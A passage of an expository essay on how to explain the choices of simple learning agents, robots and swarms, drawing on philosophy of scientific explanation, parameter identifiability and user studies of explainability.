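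Explaining an unlikely choice is harder. An hour earlier, the agent ignored the man, though it had only a 12% chance of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out three incompatible accounts that philosophers have given of such events. Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation must make the event highly probable. By that standard, the model explains why the agent helps people but can never explain why it ignores one. Wesley Salmon disagreed. If treated patients have a 20% chance of recovering quickly from an infection, and no further factor separates those who do from those who don't, then in Salmon's view the same facts explain both the quick recoveries and the slow ones. A third view is that a statistical theory explains only the odds, not individual outcomes.

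The dispute matters less for a program with a complete log than for radioactive decay. The log shows a draw of 0.93 for the man. Given that draw, the choice was certain, and any draw below 0.88 would have saved him. With the same draw, the agent would also have helped if *w* had been 0.55 or more, or if *b* had been above about 5.2. "It was bad luck" is therefore correct but incomplete, and a designer who wants fewer such cases can change *w* or *b*.

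Without the draws, an explainer has little left but Salmon's account and the third option. The explainer can say that the agent ignores roughly one person in eight and that nothing in the model singled this man out. It would be false to say that he was ignored because he was far from the shore, however sensible that sounds, because the model contains no distances. But a settled agent has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of ignoring five people in a row, so an investigator who saw this should suspect that the disclosed model is not the one running.

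Most people will not be satisfied with a probability alone. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. This is accurate but doesn't give the cause the student wanted. Similarly, "It helps 88% of the time" explains why the agent helped only when it is accompanied by the weight and payoffs that produce the 88%.

### Why a derivation can count as an explanation

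It isn't obvious that deriving a number explains anything. The classic defence of the view that it can is the *covering-law* account, most influentially Hempel's version. On this account, an explanation is a valid deductive argument from true premises to a description of the thing to be explained. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must need that law to reach its conclusion. For instance, one can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that in those circumstances the outcome "was to be expected".

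The derivation of 0.88 has this form, with the governing equation and the choice rule in place of the laws, and the values of *w*, *b* and the payoffs as the circumstances. The fit is imperfect because the equation isn't a law of nature. It describes one program and stops being true when someone edits the code. *Agent-based modeling as social explanation* regards this as a profound difference. It describes Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which blue residents want a neighbourhood that is at least 50% blue and red residents want one that is at least 25% red. Over many moves, a random mix becomes highly segregated. The explanation derives this pattern from the residents' decision rules, without any law about cities, so it is still a derivation and drops only the requirement for laws.

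Two objections to the covering-law account are more serious. The better known one concerns a flagpole. We can derive the length of the pole's shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the length. But we can also derive the height from the shadow, the angle and the same laws, and nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. The rescue model allows the same reversal. From a chance of 0.88 and *b* = 4, we can derive *Q* = 0.5 and then *w* = 0.5. The arithmetic is valid, but the fact that the agent often helps people doesn't explain why it has that weight.

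The other objection is that irrelevant premises are, in Salmon's words, "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". All men who take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so he fails to become pregnant. This argument meets Hempel's conditions, but the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. Similarly, every settled rescue agent with *a* = 0.1, *b* = 4, *w* = 0.5 and these payoffs has a 0.88 chance of helping. Explaining the agent's choice with this generalisation would present the learning rate, *a*, as part of the reason, although it is irrelevant.

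The *interventionist* account, developed by James Woodward, deals with both objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), an explanation must still derive the outcome from a true causal generalisation and the actual values of its variables. The generalisation must also show how the outcome would have differed if an intervention had changed those values. An intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects the outcome only through the variable it changes.

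Suppose an engineer installs an override that makes the agent help everyone. The chance of helping rises to 1, but the weight *w* stays at 0.5. If the engineer changes *w* instead, the chance of helping changes once the agent has relearned. So the weight explains the helping, but not the other way round. The learning rate doesn't explain the helping, because changing it leaves the settled chance at 0.88. Similarly, John Jones's pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them. The change test in the table applies this account.

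Woodward's account also replaces the demand for a law with something that a program can meet. A generalisation has to hold under some range of interventions, and the wider the range, the better. Hooke's law for a spring holds until someone stretches the spring too far. For the rescue agent, combining the formula for the settled *Q* with the choice rule gives

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(3w − 1)))

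This holds for any *w*, but after each change to *w*, it fails until *Q* has settled again. Using it to explain a choice made the day after an update will probably give the wrong answer.

Michael Strevens removes irrelevant facts in a different way. He starts from a derivation that follows the causes, then deletes or weakens every premise as far as possible while the conclusion still follows. If *w* is above a third and *b* is above zero, it follows that the agent helps more often than not, so the derivation doesn't need *w* = 0.5. This matches the tipping-point answer. Explaining why the chance is 0.88 and not 0.80 would require the exact values.

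Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept the deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation, which is fair as a description of how people talk. The derivation is still useful because it shows that the weight, the payoffs and *b* are together enough to produce 0.88, with no hidden rule contributing. Changing *w* and watching the chance fall shows only that the weight matters.

### When behaviour does not reveal the parameters

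All of this assumes that the explainer knows the parameters. Many explainers have only watched the agent and infer its parameters from its choices. The rescue model shows how this inference can fail.

A second agent has *w* = 2/3 and *b* = 2. Its reward for helping is −1 + 3 × 2/3 = 1, so *Q* settles at 1, *bQ* is 2 and the chance of helping is again 0.88. Nobody could tell the two agents apart by counting rescues, but they differ in ways that an explanation ought to mention. The second agent gives more weight to others and follows its estimates less closely.

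Watching them learn doesn't help either. Multiplying the update rule by *b* gives

bQ becomes bQ + a(bu − bQ)

Both agents start with *bQ* at 0 and have *bu* equal to 2, so *bQ* is the same in both after each act of helping. The choice rule depends only on *bQ*, so if the agents get the same random draws, they make the same choice at every encounter. The same is true for every pair of *w* and *b* that satisfies *b*(3*w* − 1) = 2, such as *w* = 0.4 with *b* = 10, or *w* = 1 with *b* = 1.

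A change in the situation separates them. Suppose the benefit to the other person falls from 3 to 1 and both agents relearn.

| Agent | Chance at benefit 3 | Settled Q at benefit 1 | Chance at benefit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5, *b* = 4 | 0.88 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| *w* = 2/3, *b* = 2 | 0.88 | −0.33 | 0.34 |

In a hundred encounters at the lower benefit, one agent would make about 12 rescues and the other about 34, a difference large enough to tell them apart easily. At a benefit of 1.75, their chances of making a rescue are 0.38 and 0.58, so only one of them is more likely than not to make it.

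Even this test works only if the observer knows the cost of helping. An agent with *w* = 1 and *b* = 2 for which helping costs 2 has the same chance of helping as the *w* = 0.5 agent at every level of benefit, so varying the benefit cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, the observer would have to learn the cost from another source or inspect the code.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the problem in general form. Let *o* stand for everything one can observe and *z* for something hidden, such as a parameter or a mechanism. The observations have some distribution *p*(*o*). A proposed explanation adds a rule *q*(*z* | *o*) for how likely each hidden value is, given what one observes. Together they give a joint distribution

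p(o) × q(z | o)

Adding this up over all values of *z* gives *p*(*o*), whatever *q* is. Every explanation of this kind therefore fits the observations perfectly, and there are infinitely many unless something restricts *q*. More observations of the same sort only pin down *p*(*o*) more precisely, so they don't help to choose between the explanations. In one of Mukundan and colleagues' examples, the number of recorded cases in an epidemic depends on how many people are infected and what share of infections doctors detect, so the same count can fit a large outbreak with poor detection or a small one with good detection.

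Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, make the related claim that infinitely many explanations can fit a given decision by an AI system, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point. Infinitely many may still fit any finite set of decisions, though only one matches the process that produced them. Their argument depends on data being limited, but even unlimited data would not distinguish the two rescue agents if the payoffs stayed the same, because the agents would always agree.

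Inspecting a system's internals does not always yield a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny neural network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to enumerate every *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. For each circuit they then looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found about 536 on average. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of such explanations from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the choice to one.

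The researchers knew every weight in that network but had no unique way to simplify the weights into logic gates. The rescue agent avoids this difficulty because its explanation cites the model's own numbers without simplifying them. Disclosing an agent's parameters therefore shows what they are, but it shows what they do together only if the model is small enough for people to use without simplifying it.

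*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes two ways to reduce the number of possible explanations. One is to restrict which explanations are admissible, as an observer does by assuming that the cost of helping is 1. Such a restriction needs its own justification, because otherwise the observer has assumed the answer. The other is to ask richer questions of the system, usually through interventions, as with the change in benefit. When several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

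Such a report would still be useful for the rescue agent. Given the known payoffs and a chance of 0.88, every surviving pair has *w* above a third. An observer can therefore state with confidence that the agent's weight on others exceeds a third, but should not say by how much. Mukundan and colleagues conclude from cases like this that one may act on a range of possible values if every value in the range would justify the action.

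### Whether the explanation has to be the true one

Some researchers doubt that any of this is a problem. Sheh and Monteath report that much of the literature, especially in cognitive science, accepts that an explanation can be useful if it matches the decisions, even if it isn't the "one true" explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the system. They give an example from physics, where physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

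*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this pragmatic view and treats explanations as models for prediction and control. It also considers the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. It argues that realists have even more reason than pragmatists to worry about rival explanations that fit equally well, because a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

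How much the true parameter values matter depends on what people will do with the explanation. Somebody who only wants to know how often the rescue agent will help where the benefit is always 3 will get the right answer even if they wrongly believe that *w* is 2/3 and *b* is 2. An engineer with the same belief who plans to use the agent where the benefit is 1.75 would expect it to help 58% of the time, when the real figure is 38%. So the pragmatist also has a reason to care about the true parameters whenever conditions might change, as they often do.

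Sheh and Monteath think the kind of explanation needed depends on its purpose. If a service robot has surprised its user, they think an explanation the user will accept may be better than a true one, provided it is plausible in the situations the user will meet. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they require an explanation drawn from the actual decision process. Miller goes further in one passage and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way.

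That suggestion seems risky. As Sheh and Monteath note, users may be unable to tell an explanation of the real process from a story that merely fits the behaviour. A person who accepts the story may later rely on it in a situation where it fails. The wrong parameters also don't help an investigator who wants to know what produced a past choice, even if they predict every choice in the log. Accepting an account that merely fits is easiest to justify when nobody can find out more, but anyone can look up the rescue agent's *b* on the disclosure page and see that it is 4.

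## Explaining why the agent's behaviour settles where it does

The explanation of the stranger's rescue assumed that *Q*, the agent's estimate of the value of helping, had settled at 0.5. Anyone who asks why the agent *usually* helps also wants to know why *Q* settled there. They may be asking where the behaviour settles, how fast, or whether it settles at all, and the answers depend on different parameters.

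### Where, how fast and whether

After each act of helping, the rescue agent adds *a*(*u* − *Q*) to *Q*, where *a* is the learning rate and *u* is the reward. This update leaves *Q* unchanged only when *Q* equals *u*, so *u* is the model's *resting point*. *u* depends only on the payoffs and on *w*, the weight on the other person's welfare, so *Q* still settles at 0.5 if the learning rate or the starting value changes.

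To find the speed, subtract *u* from both sides of the update rule. The gap between *Q* and *u* then follows

new gap = (1 − a) × old gap

With *a* = 0.1, each act of helping closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After 7 acts the agent has closed just over half of the original gap (0.9^7 = 0.48 of it remains), and after 29 acts it has closed 95%. These figures don't depend on *w*.

The agent learns only when it helps, and if it helps with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* encounters on average for each act. Adding these up from *Q* = 0 gives about 38 encounters for the first 29 acts. An agent with *w* = 0.2, whose estimate is falling towards −0.4, helps less and less often and needs about 121. The two agents have the same learning rate, though an observer might well call the second a slower learner.

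*Q* settles only if the factor 1 − *a* lies between −1 and 1, because only then does the gap shrink. This means *a* must be above 0 and below 2. Between 1 and 2, the estimate overshoots *u* each time, but by less and less. At exactly 2, it alternates between 0 and 1. Above 2, the swings grow, and the choice rule can then stop the agent from helping. If a programmer types 2.5 instead of 0.25, for example, four acts of helping take *Q* from 0 to 1.25, −0.63, 2.19 and then −2.03. At −2.03 the chance of helping is about 0.0003, so the agent practically stops helping and doesn't get the experience that would correct the estimate. Someone watching would see it consistently ignore people and might attribute this to a low *w* rather than to the typing error in *a*.

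So far the reward has been the same every time. Suppose instead that it varies randomly around *u* with variance *s*². The rule for the gap becomes

new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + a × noise

and *Q* never stops moving. Its variance *V* levels off when each update adds as much as it removes, which means that *V* = (1 − *a*)²*V* + *a*²*s*². Solving for *V* gives

V = s² × a / (2 − a)

At *a* = 0.1, *V* is about 5% of the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, *Q* varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and one standard deviation either way moves the chance of helping to 0.75 or 0.95. Lowering *a* to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation of *Q* to 0.07, but the agent then needs 69 acts to close half of any gap. A learning rate that shrinks with experience can eliminate this variation, but it leaves the agent hardly reacting when the payoffs change.

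Noise also changes how often the agent helps on average. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the agent with *a* = 0.1 helps in about 83% of encounters instead of 88%. A run of bad luck lowers *Q*, so the agent helps less often and takes longer to learn that helping is worthwhile. After a run of good luck, it helps more often and corrects *Q* sooner. With *a* = 0.01, the average returns to 88%. The learning rate therefore helps explain the settled behaviour when rewards are noisy, although it was irrelevant when they were steady.

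| Fact to explain | What makes a difference |
|---|---|
| *Q* settles at 0.5 | *w*, cost, benefit |
| The settled chance of helping is 0.88 | *w*, cost, benefit, *b* |
| Half the gap closes in 7 acts of helping | *a* |
| 95% of the gap closes in about 38 encounters | *a*, *b*, *w*, cost, benefit, starting *Q* |
| *Q* settles instead of swinging ever wider | *a* is between 0 and 2 |
| *Q* keeps wandering by about 0.23 | *a*, size of the noise |

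### An agent with two resting points

The rescue agent's starting point stops mattering because every starting value of *Q* leads to the same place. Other agents can end up in different places with identical parameters. Suppose a robot hears two people call for help at once, one on its left and one on its right, and can reach only one of them. Let *x* be its leaning, positive for the left and negative for the right, and let *x* change at the rate

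dx/dt = mx − x³ + k

The term *mx* strengthens the robot's leaning if *m* is positive and weakens it if *m* is negative. The term −*x*³ stops the leaning from growing without limit. The constant *k* is a bias towards the left.

With *k* = 0 and *m* below 0, the only resting point is *x* = 0, so any leaning dies away and the robot stays undecided. With *m* = 1 there are three resting points, at −1, 0 and +1, but the one at 0 is unstable. At *x* = 0.01 the rate of change is positive, so the robot drifts further left until it reaches +1, while from *x* = −0.01 it drifts to −1. This change in the resting points as *m* passes 0 is a *bifurcation*.

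The value of *m* explains why the robot commits to somebody, but not why it went left, because a robot with the same *m* might have gone right. Explaining the direction also requires the starting point, which affects how long the robot hesitates too. The robot takes 5.3 units of time to get from 0.01 to 0.9, but only 1.3 from 0.5.

A bias moves the dividing line. With *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, the stable resting points are at 1.09 and −0.88, and the dividing line is at −0.21. A robot that starts at −0.1 now ends up on the left although it was leaning right. A robot that had already settled on the right before the bias appeared stays there. Two robots with the same parameters and the same bias can therefore do opposite things indefinitely, and only their histories explain the difference.

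A large enough bias *k* eliminates the right-hand outcome, which exists only if *x* − *x*³ = −*k* for some negative *x*. For negative *x*, the lowest value of *x* − *x*³ is −0.385, at *x* = −0.577. If *k* is above 0.385, the agent therefore ends up on the left wherever it starts, and its history is again not needed to explain the outcome.

Reverdy (2020), in *Dynamical, Value-Based Decision Making Among N Options*, built a decision mechanism for autonomous systems on this kind of equation. In the two-option version, *m* stands for how valuable the options are, so the agent stays undecided between poor options, which gives it time to collect more information. Reverdy also simplified an earlier model by Seeley and colleagues. When both values are very large, and after a change of time scale, it comes down to

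dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x + 1.5d)

where *d* is the difference between the two values divided by their average. The resting points are full commitment to either option, at +1 and −1, and a dividing line at −1.5*d*. If the options are worth 3 and 2, *d* is 0.4 and the line is at −0.6, so an uncommitted agent picks the better option, but an agent already committed to the worse one beyond −0.6 keeps to it. Once the better option is worth more than twice the other, the line passes −1 and every agent ends up choosing it.

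When there are more than two options, Reverdy arranges the decision as a tree of two-way choices. An explainer can then address each choice separately, but must also disclose how the tree is laid out.

*Fast-and-flexible decision-making with modulatory interactions* (Moreno-Morton, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2024) studies networks of agents whose opinions fade towards neutral unless other agents' opinions reinforce them. A parameter called attention sets the strength of this reinforcement. The undecided state becomes unstable when attention exceeds 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influence weights, roughly the most that the network can amplify a shared pattern of opinion. For five agents in a ring, each influenced by its two neighbours with weight 1, λ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. The paper then lets one agent's opinion strengthen or weaken the link between two others.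 This doesn't move the threshold, but it can change how the agents behave near it, for instance by making both indecision and commitment stable over some range of attention. The influence weights therefore explain when the undecided state becomes unstable, and the added interactions help explain how the agents behave after that.

### Tipping points in real robots

Bifurcations like these also occur in machines. *From Vision to Decision* (Wang, Sebastián and colleagues, 2026) uses one to steer a small drone towards one of several visible targets. Each simulated neuron holds the drone's current preference for flying in a particular direction in the camera image, and the drone flies in the average of these directions, weighted by preference. Two equal targets far ahead look close together, so the drone heads between them. As it approaches, the angle between them widens until the middle course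 becomes unstable and the drone turns towards one.

For a reduced model with two equal targets, the critical angle θ follows from

(g/4) μ [1 − tanh((g/4)(2 − μ))] = 1, with μ = 1 − cos θ

where *g* is the gain, a parameter that sets how sharply the neurons respond. The smallest critical angle is about 124°, at a gain of about 5.87, and any other gain makes the drone wait for a wider angle. So the gain explains how long the drone puts off its decision, at least in the reduced model. In the full model, where targets grow in the image as the drone approaches, simulated robots turned at angles below 124°. Anyone who cited the computed angle to explain where a real drone turned would be citing the wrong number, although the mechanism would be right.

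In ten flights with a real drone and two symmetrical targets, the drone flew straight on and turned at about the same place each time. It is harder to say why it turned left on a given flight, because the equations amplify tiny differences near the tipping point. The cause may be a slightly larger patch of colour in one half of the image or noise in the sensor. In simulations with symmetrical targets, the choices split about evenly. When the targets were about equally far away, an alternative controller trained by reinforcement learning favoured whichever target came at a particular place in its list of inputs, so "It went to the nearest one" would have been a plausible but false explanation of its choices.

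Wang and colleagues also found a way to tell when the drone decides. They track a number that measures how quickly a small disturbance to the neurons' activity dies away, and this number spikes towards zero when the drone is about to commit. In the two-outcome equation, *m* has the same role near *x* = 0. An investigator with a log of the neurons' activity and inputs could use this number to show when a drone decided, even if they couldn't tell from the log why it took the direction it did.

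The closest comparison of equations with machines comes from a robot swarm. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) had small robots decide together whether a floor had more red or more blue tiles. Each robot holds an opinion and occasionally updates it, usually by listening to a neighbour. Under the *direct-switch* rule, it copies the neighbour's opinion. Under *cross-inhibition*, which resembles the way honeybees choose a nest, a robot that hears the opposite opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. In a fraction *h* of updates, the robot ignores its neighbours and bases its opinion on the colour of the tile beneath it.

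For direct-switch, the share *r* of robots in favour of red changes at the rate

dr/dt = (1 − h)(q − p) r(1 − r) + h[q(1 − r) − pr]

where *q* and *p* are the shares of red and blue tiles. This has a single stable resting point. With 52% red tiles and *h* = 0.05, *r* settles at 0.68 from any start. The basic cross-inhibition equations, in one of the paper's two versions, have two stable resting points for the same numbers: about 95% of robots for red, or about 94% for blue. A swarm that starts evenly split can drift to either. So if a cross-inhibition swarm picks the wrong colour, the tiles and the rule explain why almost everyone agrees, while the start and the accidents of who met whom explain why they agree on blue.

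The researchers checked the equations against simulations of 100 robots and against 24 experiments with 50 real ones. The basic equations matched the simulations only qualitatively, while a longer set that includes the time robots spend exploring and broadcasting matched them closely. The real robots followed the same trends, with small deviations near full agreement, probably because some got stuck at the edge of the arena. The 68% above is therefore good evidence that the swarm has one resting point, but not a reliable estimate of exactly where it is.

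The equations also assume an infinitely large swarm, in which chance averages out. In simulations, swarms of 200 chose the worse option less often than swarms of 50, so swarm size helps explain how likely a mistake is. A moderate level of noise, *h*, can also help by removing the worse resting point, so the swarm no longer gets trapped there.

Robots that check the floor, stubborn robots that never change their opinion, and attackers who alter messages all enter the equations through the same terms. Investigators can therefore use the equations to explain why a swarm settled on blue, but they have to read the robots' logs to find out whether it was sabotaged.

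### What the rules of a simulated society explain

When a model has more interacting parts, it becomes difficult to derive where the agent's behaviour settles, so researchers run simulations instead. For example, only some of the results in Stenseke's island world can be derived by hand from its published rules.

A hundred agents set out each day for one of four islands, only one of which has food. Each agent has values for courage, generosity and honesty, all on a scale from −1 to +1. When asked for food, an agent gives some if its generosity is above 0. When asked where the food is, it tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and it knows the answer, and lies if its honesty is below 0. All three values start at random and change with experience. When an agent dies, a new one replaces it, usually with the average values of two randomly chosen parents.

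The reward scheme determines which actions the learning strengthens. Selfish agents lose reward when they rescue or share and gain it when they refuse. Praise/blame agents gain reward when other agents praise them for courage, generosity and honesty, and lose it when blamed. A third scheme mixes selfish and selfless rewards. In some populations, agents could also copy the values of a *moral exemplar*, a more successful agent with the same reward scheme. Stenseke ran each condition ten times for 1,000 cycles.

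| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.45 | 0.51 |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 0.26 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.08 | 0.91 |
| Praise/blame | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.80 | 0.03 |

The paper's graphs divide deaths per cycle by 5, and the rates in the table must be divided by 5 too. Each agent has a 0.1 chance of falling into the water, so about ten fall per cycle, and in a selfish population they all drown. A selfish population's rate could be as low as 3.04 only after this division, and that rate represents about 15 deaths per cycle.

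The rules also explain most of the drownings in the other conditions. A rescue in a stream of level *s* succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2, and otherwise both agents die, so an attempt costs 1 + *s* lives on average. Ignoring the call costs one life. Attempts therefore save lives only when *s* is below 0. If all agents have the same courage *c* and somebody is always on the same bridge, averaging over streams gives

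deaths per fall = (1 + c)²/4 + (1 − c)/2

The formula gives 1 for complete cowards (*c* = −1), 0.75 at *c* = 0, and 1 again for agents who attempt every rescue (*c* = +1). Stenseke found it somewhat unexpected that praise/blame agents did only marginally better than agents that learned nothing, and partly explained it by their reckless self-sacrifice. Under the formula, a population that praise has made fully courageous loses as many agents to drowning as one that never attempts a rescue.

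Some starvation follows from the rules too. The food moves every four days, and on the first day agents have only a one-in-four chance of guessing where it is. Even if every agent knew the location on the other three days, each would collect an average of 3.25 portions of 1.25 units, or about 4.06 units, and eat 4. The surplus is only about 0.06 units, so any ignorance or lying leaves the population short.

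It took a simulation to find out how many agents starve under each scheme, because the number depends on who asks whom, who has drowned and who is near the end of their reserves. The simulation also measured the effect of exemplars. Copying them slightly lowered the death rate under the selfish/selfless scheme and raised it by a third under the selfish one. The increase may be because selfish agents neither gain nor lose by lying, so a population that copies its most successful member may pick up that member's dishonesty by accident and then starve. Running the selfish condition again with honesty fixed at +1 would test this.

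The best result in the table is the hardest to explain. The selfish/selfless reward scheme had the lowest death rates, but it is the only one of the three schemes that the paper doesn't describe. Stenseke offers the software on request, but readers can't tell from the paper alone what rewards those agents learned from.

A further problem concerns begging. An agent begs when its begging factor exceeds 0.2, and the paper defines that factor as

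(1 − reserve / maximum reserve) × (generosity + 1) / 2

The accompanying prose describes this as hunger multiplied by selfishness, and says that hungrier and more selfish agents are more likely to beg. Under the equation, begging does rise with hunger, but it also rises with generosity. If two agents each have 2 units left out of a possible 10, the one with a generosity of −0.8 has a factor of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and does not beg. The one with a generosity of +0.8 has a factor of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and begs. Someone who had read the prose would naturally explain that the second agent begged because it was selfish, when under the equation it begged because it was generous.

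Perhaps the printed equation is wrong and the program uses 1 − generosity. The model would then behave differently from the printed version, because in a fully generous population everyone would be willing to give but nobody would ever ask. The description of sharing is also inconsistent. In one place the giver's reserve falls and the beggar's rises, and in another the reverse happens. Only the code can show which version produced the death rates.

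Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, argues that every simulation run is a strict deduction from the rules, the starting values and the random seed, in reply to the objection that running a simulation explains nothing. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it," but growing a pattern isn't enough to explain it. In Epstein's example, a model might reproduce where an ancient people settled by having them stumble around backwards and blindfolded, and nobody would accept that as the explanation.

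That seems right, and it limits what the ten repeats can show. They show that the selfish rules lead to many deaths, but because each run uses every rule at once, they don't show which ones mattered. To find out, somebody has to change one rule and run it again, as with the parameters of the rescue agent. The drowning formula isolates the effect of courage without any runs.

### Learners that face one another

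The rescue agent's *Q* settles because the reward it is chasing stays put. When two agents learn from each other's behaviour, each one's reward moves as the other learns. Suppose agent A does better when it patrols the same bridge as agent B, while B does better alone. Let *x* and *y* be their leanings towards the left bridge, and let each agent adjust in steps of size *a*:

x becomes x + ay
y becomes y − ax

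A follows B, B moves away, and the pair goes round in a circle about once every 63 steps when the learning rate *a* is 0.1. Each step also multiplies *x*² + *y*² by 1 + *a*², so the circle slowly widens. The only resting point is *x* = *y* = 0, and the agents move away from it at any positive learning rate, even one that would guarantee that a learner on its own settles.

Epstein makes a related complaint about economics, where explaining a pattern often means showing that it is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody would gain by changing their behaviour alone. Such a proof doesn't show that real agents would reach the pattern in a reasonable time, or at all.

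Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that computing equilibria is not always practical when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for past moves or try to influence later ones. They therefore simulated pairs of learning agents in three games. In each round, both agents choose to cooperate or defect, then update their estimates of what each action is worth given what both did in the previous round. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and they repeated this 100 times with new random seeds and starting conditions.

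In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, two selfish agents always ended up defecting. The payoffs explain this without reference to chance. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and the defector 4. Cooperating is best against a cooperator and defecting is best against a defector, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both last. Two selfish agents ended in mutual defection in 36% of runs. The parameters were the same in every run, so they can explain why mutual defection is possible but not why a particular pair ended there. The seed and the starting conditions explain that, much as the starting point determines whether the two-outcome equation ends at +1 or −1.

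Tennant and colleagues also gave some agents moral rewards, including one type that gets the most when both players receive equal payoffs. When this type played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, the game ended in mutual defection half the time. Judging by the reward formula, this is probably because mutual cooperation (which pays 3 each) and mutual defection (2 each) are both perfectly equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better outcome.

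The same type of agent exploited other, more cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. An explanation based on the reward formula would have been wrong here, because the agent was still learning. When the researchers ran the experiment for longer, it slowly moved to full cooperation. Its behaviour after 10,000 rounds might have looked like a settled trait, so an explainer should first check that the agent has converged, most simply by extending the run.

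The other agents in a population can affect an agent's behaviour as much as its own reward does. In the 2023 experiments, selfish agents defected against every type of opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) studied mixed populations in a repeated version of the game where agents selected their partners. There, certain types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards more cooperation. The explanation for why one of those selfish agents cooperates lies partly in its own parameters and partly in which other agents it learned among, and a log of that agent alone would not contain the second part.

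## Testing whether people understand the agent

An explanation of the rescue agent can have every number right and still leave a listener unable to predict what the agent will do next. The developer can't discover this by checking the model, because understandability also depends on the person. Somebody has to give people the explanation and then ask them questions.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers working on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning routinely leave people out of their evaluations. Researchers who do include people tend to ask participants how confident they feel or how well they think they understand, which gives only the participants' opinion. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*,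 cite a survey of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included user studies.

### What to ask

The simplest test is to describe a situation and ask people what the agent will do. *ReShap* (2026), for example, shows participants moments from Atari games together with a readable version of the agent's decision rule, and asks them to work out its next action.

People could pass this test on the rescue agent without understanding the agent. Once *Q* has settled at 0.5, the agent helps in 88% of encounters, so a person who always answers "it helps" is right 88% of the time. Someone who knows the whole model but not the random draws can't expect to do better. A fairer test would also include encounters in which the benefit to the other person is 1 instead of 3 and the agent has had time to relearn, so that it helps 12% of the time. If half the encounters are of each kind, a person who always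 answers "it helps" scores 50%, while a person who understands the model still scores 88%.

Predicting the agent in a new situation is harder, because remembering its past choices is not enough. But people with a wrong idea of the agent can still pass. For example, someone who believes that *w* is 2/3 and *b* is 2 makes the right prediction at a benefit of 1 and the wrong one at 1.75. So the tester has to pick situations in which the likely misunderstandings lead to different answers.

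In a third kind of question, the tester asks what would have changed a choice. This comes closest to testing whether the person understands the cause of the behaviour, but they can answer by repeating a sentence from the explanation, so the tester should ask about a change that the explanation didn't mention. The wording can also be ambiguous. "Would the agent still usually help if its weight were 0.2?" has two correct answers, depending on whether the agent has relearned since the change. A person who gives the unexpected answer may have understood the agent but misread the question.

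The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people how well they understand the agent. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with *placebic* ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. People rated the two kinds as equally satisfying, but those who received the useful ones did significantly better on objective tests of their mental model, meaning their internal picture of how the system works.

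### Predicting well without knowing the rule

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people who predict an agent well can also say how it decides. They showed 200 people a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted parts of each curve, and the researchers varied how much of the highlighting fell on that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 new curves.

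| Highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 85% | 63% | not given |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

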